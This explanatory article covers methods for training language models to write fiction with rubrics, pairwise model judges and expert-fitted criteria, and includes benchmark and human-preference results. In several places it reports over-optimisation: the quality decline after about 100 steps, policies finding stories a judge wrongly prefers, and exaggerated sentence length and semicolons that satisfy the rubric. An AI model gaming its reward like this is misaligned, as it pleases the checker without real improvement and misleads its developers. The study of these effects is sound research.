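Story C's reward is ¼ × 1/3 + ¼ × 1/3 + ½ × 3/3 = 0.67, the highest of the four. Before the third criterion was added, A and B would have tied for the highest reward at 0.83, and C would have received only 0.33. With equal weights for all three criteria, B would have the highest reward at 0.67, and C would receive 0.56. Giving half the weight to the newest criterion strongly pushes the policy towards what it hasn't yet practised, while B still receives an above-average reward for its good plot.

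The four rewards must average exactly 0.5, because each win for one story is a loss for another. The average therefore can't rise while the stories stay the same, as it did with the fixed rubric. It also can't show whether training is working, so the researchers need another measure of progress. Comparisons don't correct the judge's biases either. If the judge favours sentimental endings, the most sentimental story still wins until all eight are equally sentimental, and even then that criterion doesn't reward a less sentimental ending.

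A later criterion may do so; the seventh, for example, penalises moralising conclusions. To decide when to move to the next criterion, Motwani and colleagues trained models on single criteria for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, a small-scale case of over-optimisation. Switching after 100 steps is meant to keep the improvement and avoid the decline. By the end, each of the 12 older criteria has a weight of only 1/24.

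### How much better were the stories?

Three people with professional experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original Qwen3-4B. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Its lead was smallest on coherence, where they preferred it 61.5% of the time. All three agreed on 71% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.55, which is in the same range as the agreement among experts in the reader study.

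The benchmarks point the same way, with model judges in place of people. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original:

| Benchmark and judge | Fixed rubric | Rubric Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, GPT-5.2 | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing v3, GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing v3, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% |

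The results are less clear when the judges score stories one at a time. On a benchmark that requires ten given elements in every story, the original model scored 77.0, the one trained on the fixed rubric 80.3 and the one trained on the curriculum 80.9. On Creative Writing v3, Claude scored the new stories slightly lower than the original model's, at 40.0 compared with 40.8, although it preferred the new stories in direct comparison.

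For fiction, the comparisons seem to matter more than the curriculum that the method is named after. The model won 69.6% on FictionBench with comparisons and no curriculum, but only 55.7% with the curriculum and ordinary scores, less than with the fixed rubric. Each FictionBench evaluation covers only 40 pairs of stories, so the 4-point difference between 69.6% and 73.9% could easily be chance. With random criteria hidden from the judge, a remedy that Yang and colleagues had tested on medical and science questions, the model won 65.7%.

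The researchers ordered the criteria like a writing course, from basics to originality, but the order made no visible difference. Three random orders did as well or better, at 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. The curriculum most clearly helped the model keep more of its variety, which may be why it kept improving for more than 1,000 steps.

On health questions, by contrast, the curriculum with ordinary scores produced nearly all of the gain, 13.4% against 14.6% for the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparing answers adds little here because a judge can quite reliably score an item such as whether an answer lists the side effects by looking at that answer alone.

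None of these tests compared the model with a human writer. The trained Qwen3-4B still did worse than the larger untrained versions, winning 40% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model (up from 12% before training) and 28% with the 14-billion-parameter model (up from 2%). The method helped larger models more, and the trained 14-billion-parameter version won 75% of comparisons with its original. Nobody has reported trying the method on a leading model.

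### Is judging easier than writing?

The method has no judge stronger than the model it trains. It depends on the idea that a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes, much as a reader can enjoy a novel without being able to produce one. Motwani and colleagues call the difference the generation–verification gap and define it as

gap = V(N) − G

where G is the average quality of a single story by the model, and V(N) is the average quality of the story that the same model picks as the best of N. They had Qwen3-4B write several stories for a prompt, compare all the pairs and pick the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the picks, and they won more than half of their comparisons from N = 2 upwards. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

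For two stories, the gap splits neatly into two factors:

gap = (average difference in quality) × (the judge's skill)

If the judge is equally reliable on every pair, its skill is the probability of picking the better story minus one half. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, two stories for the same prompt typically differ by 0.2, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time. The judge's skill is then 0.2, and multiplying it by the typical difference in quality gives a gap of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A small training step raises quality in proportion to this gap.

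The formula also implies that progress can end in three ways. The stories may all become equally good, which keeping them varied guards against. The judge may lose the ability to tell them apart. Or the policy may find stories that the judge wrongly prefers, which makes the gap negative. Changing the criterion is supposed to delay this last problem.

But a positive gap is a much weaker claim than "judging is easier than writing". A judge that picks the better story 51% of the time already has a positive gap. The gap compares the model's choice with a random choice among its own stories, so a model with a positive gap may still fail to recognise a story far better than any of them.

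A more serious weakness is that another model, GPT-5.2, measured the quality. If GPT-5.2 and Qwen both favour tidy endings and familiar similes, GPT-5.2 will score Qwen's picks highly whether or not a person would find them better. The gap would then measure how much the two models' preferences overlap.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 500 pairs of stories for which professional screenwriters had chosen the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the screenwriters on only 60% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 on 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that the team trained for the task, partly on screenwriters' choices, reached 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are older than GPT-5.2, which may agree with screenwriters more often.

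Agreement of 60% could still be enough for training, because random mistakes largely cancel out, though mistakes that all go the same way don't. The best evidence for Motwani and colleagues comes from the three human readers. Their 70.5% is close to the 73.9% from GPT-5.2 on FictionBench, so the model's taste and theirs can't have been very different at this level of writing. People could test the premise directly by judging the stories that Qwen picked from its own before any training.

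### Fitting the rubric to admired writers

Model judges look less trustworthy when the writing is more skilled. In the Meta paper *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues removed a section from well-written scientific papers and had leading models write a replacement. Other models then compared the two and preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. When a model wrote a rubric for each section first, the replacement scored higher every time.

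The researchers assume that the expert's text is better and conclude that the rubrics must be wrong. They therefore fit the rubrics to the experts. For fiction, the method works as follows:

1. The team takes novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, all out of copyright, and prefers lesser-read titles that a model is less likely to have memorised.
2. A model reads about 2,500 words of a novel and writes the next 300 or so.
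3. The same model, shown only the earlier text, writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria. It then uses the rubric to score both the author's continuation and its own.
4. A second model sees where the author scored too low, and rewrites the instructions for writing rubrics so as to widen the author's lead.
5. After several rounds of this, a policy trains on the resulting rubrics.

The team can then look for new rubrics that separate the author from the trained policy, and repeat the process until no rubric does. They ran it once for stories.

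The change in the rubrics is clearest for scientific papers. With the first rubrics, the experts' sections scored 3.4 and the model's 7.6. With the rewritten rubrics, the experts' sections scored 5.0 and the model's 2.7. The early rubrics listed everything a section might mention, so they rewarded sections that condensed the whole paper. The later ones treated leaving things out as a sign of judgement.

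Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, which is about seven times as large as Qwen3-4B. On a scale where the original author's continuation gets 10, training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2. Claude Opus 5, the best of the leading models, got 6.8. GPT-5.6 was the judge and gave its own stories only 4.4, so favouritism towards itself doesn't explain the result. But the stories were scored with the kind of rubrics that the Qwen model had trained on and the others hadn't.

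As a check, the researchers read the stories without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's to the original model's in 19 of 20 comparisons. That margin is too wide to be luck, but the sample was small, the researchers were judging their own method, and the test did not compare the trained model with the novelist.

A simple count of words and punctuation, which the paper also reports, reveals a side effect:

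| | Original authors | Before training | Trained on the rubric | Rubric plus a reward for surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Score on the rubric | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric made the sentences much longer than the authors' own and the semicolons more frequent. The policy seems to have learned an exaggerated version of old-fashioned literary prose. A small program that rewards similarity to the author's sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features mostly corrected this without changing the rubric score. The judge's scores evidently didn't depend on whether sentences averaged 27 words or 20.

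Results on scientific papers show the risk of relying on a single set of rubrics. After the first round of training, the model's score on the rubrics it had trained on rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human level. But its score on a second set, fitted later to the flaws that remained, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training on both sets fixed this. Like the curriculum, this fix changes the target, but the new criteria come from comparing the trained model with experts instead of from a list fixed in advance.

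A rubric also needs a capable judge to apply it. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the fitted rubrics, it put the model's continuations above the novelists'. This casts doubt on using the far smaller Qwen3-4B to judge fiction in general, though Motwani and colleagues only needed it to compare stories like its own.

The procedure depends on the expert's text being better. In the reader study, experts preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to those of trained writers more often than not, so a rubric fitted to the writers' side of those pairs would reward what the experts had rejected. Li and colleagues chose prize-winning authors, who are harder to beat, but a rubric could separate their novels from a modern model's prose by recognising the period. They told the instruction-rewriting model to avoid superficial differences, but the semicolons suggest that this didn't entirely work.

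They offer some evidence that the rubrics track quality. On scientific papers, the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best-written papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for the weakest. But a model had sorted the papers by quality, so this again compares one model's judgements with another's.

### What each method takes from people

Motwani and colleagues describe their method as working without human annotations. That is true of the training, but the 13 criteria came from people. The fifth is "Show, Don't Tell", the writing schools' slogan from the 1940s, and the twelfth is a consistent narrative voice. The objection that expert taste may be a convention applies to the rubric as much as to the 28 readers, but with a rubric we can't see how many other experts would have written a different one.

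| Method | What people supply | What decides between two stories |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an author | The author's complete works | Nothing: the model learns to continue the author's text |
| A judge trained on screenwriters' choices | Thousands of comparisons by professionals | A prediction of what they would choose |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | A list of 13 criteria | The original model's reading of each criterion |
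| Rubrics fitted to experts | Admired books, and the assumption that they beat the model's writing | A judge's reading of criteria that favour those books |

Of these, a written list takes the least work to produce and is the easiest to argue with. A novelist who thinks that a story should sometimes tell and not show can delete the fifth criterion and retrain the model. Nobody can edit a set of novels like that, but the novels contain qualities that no one has managed to list. The fitted rubrics are meant to combine these advantages by turning the books into readable criteria, but they leave out whatever the model writing them misses, such as sentence length.

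Fine-tuning is the only method here whose output expert readers have preferred to the work of trained writers. It has no criterion of quality of its own and relies on copying an author whom readers already admire. That makes it a poor way to go beyond the author, and it depends on books whose writers may not have agreed to their use. Li and colleagues avoided the problem of consent by using books out of copyright, but this means their criterion is about a century old.
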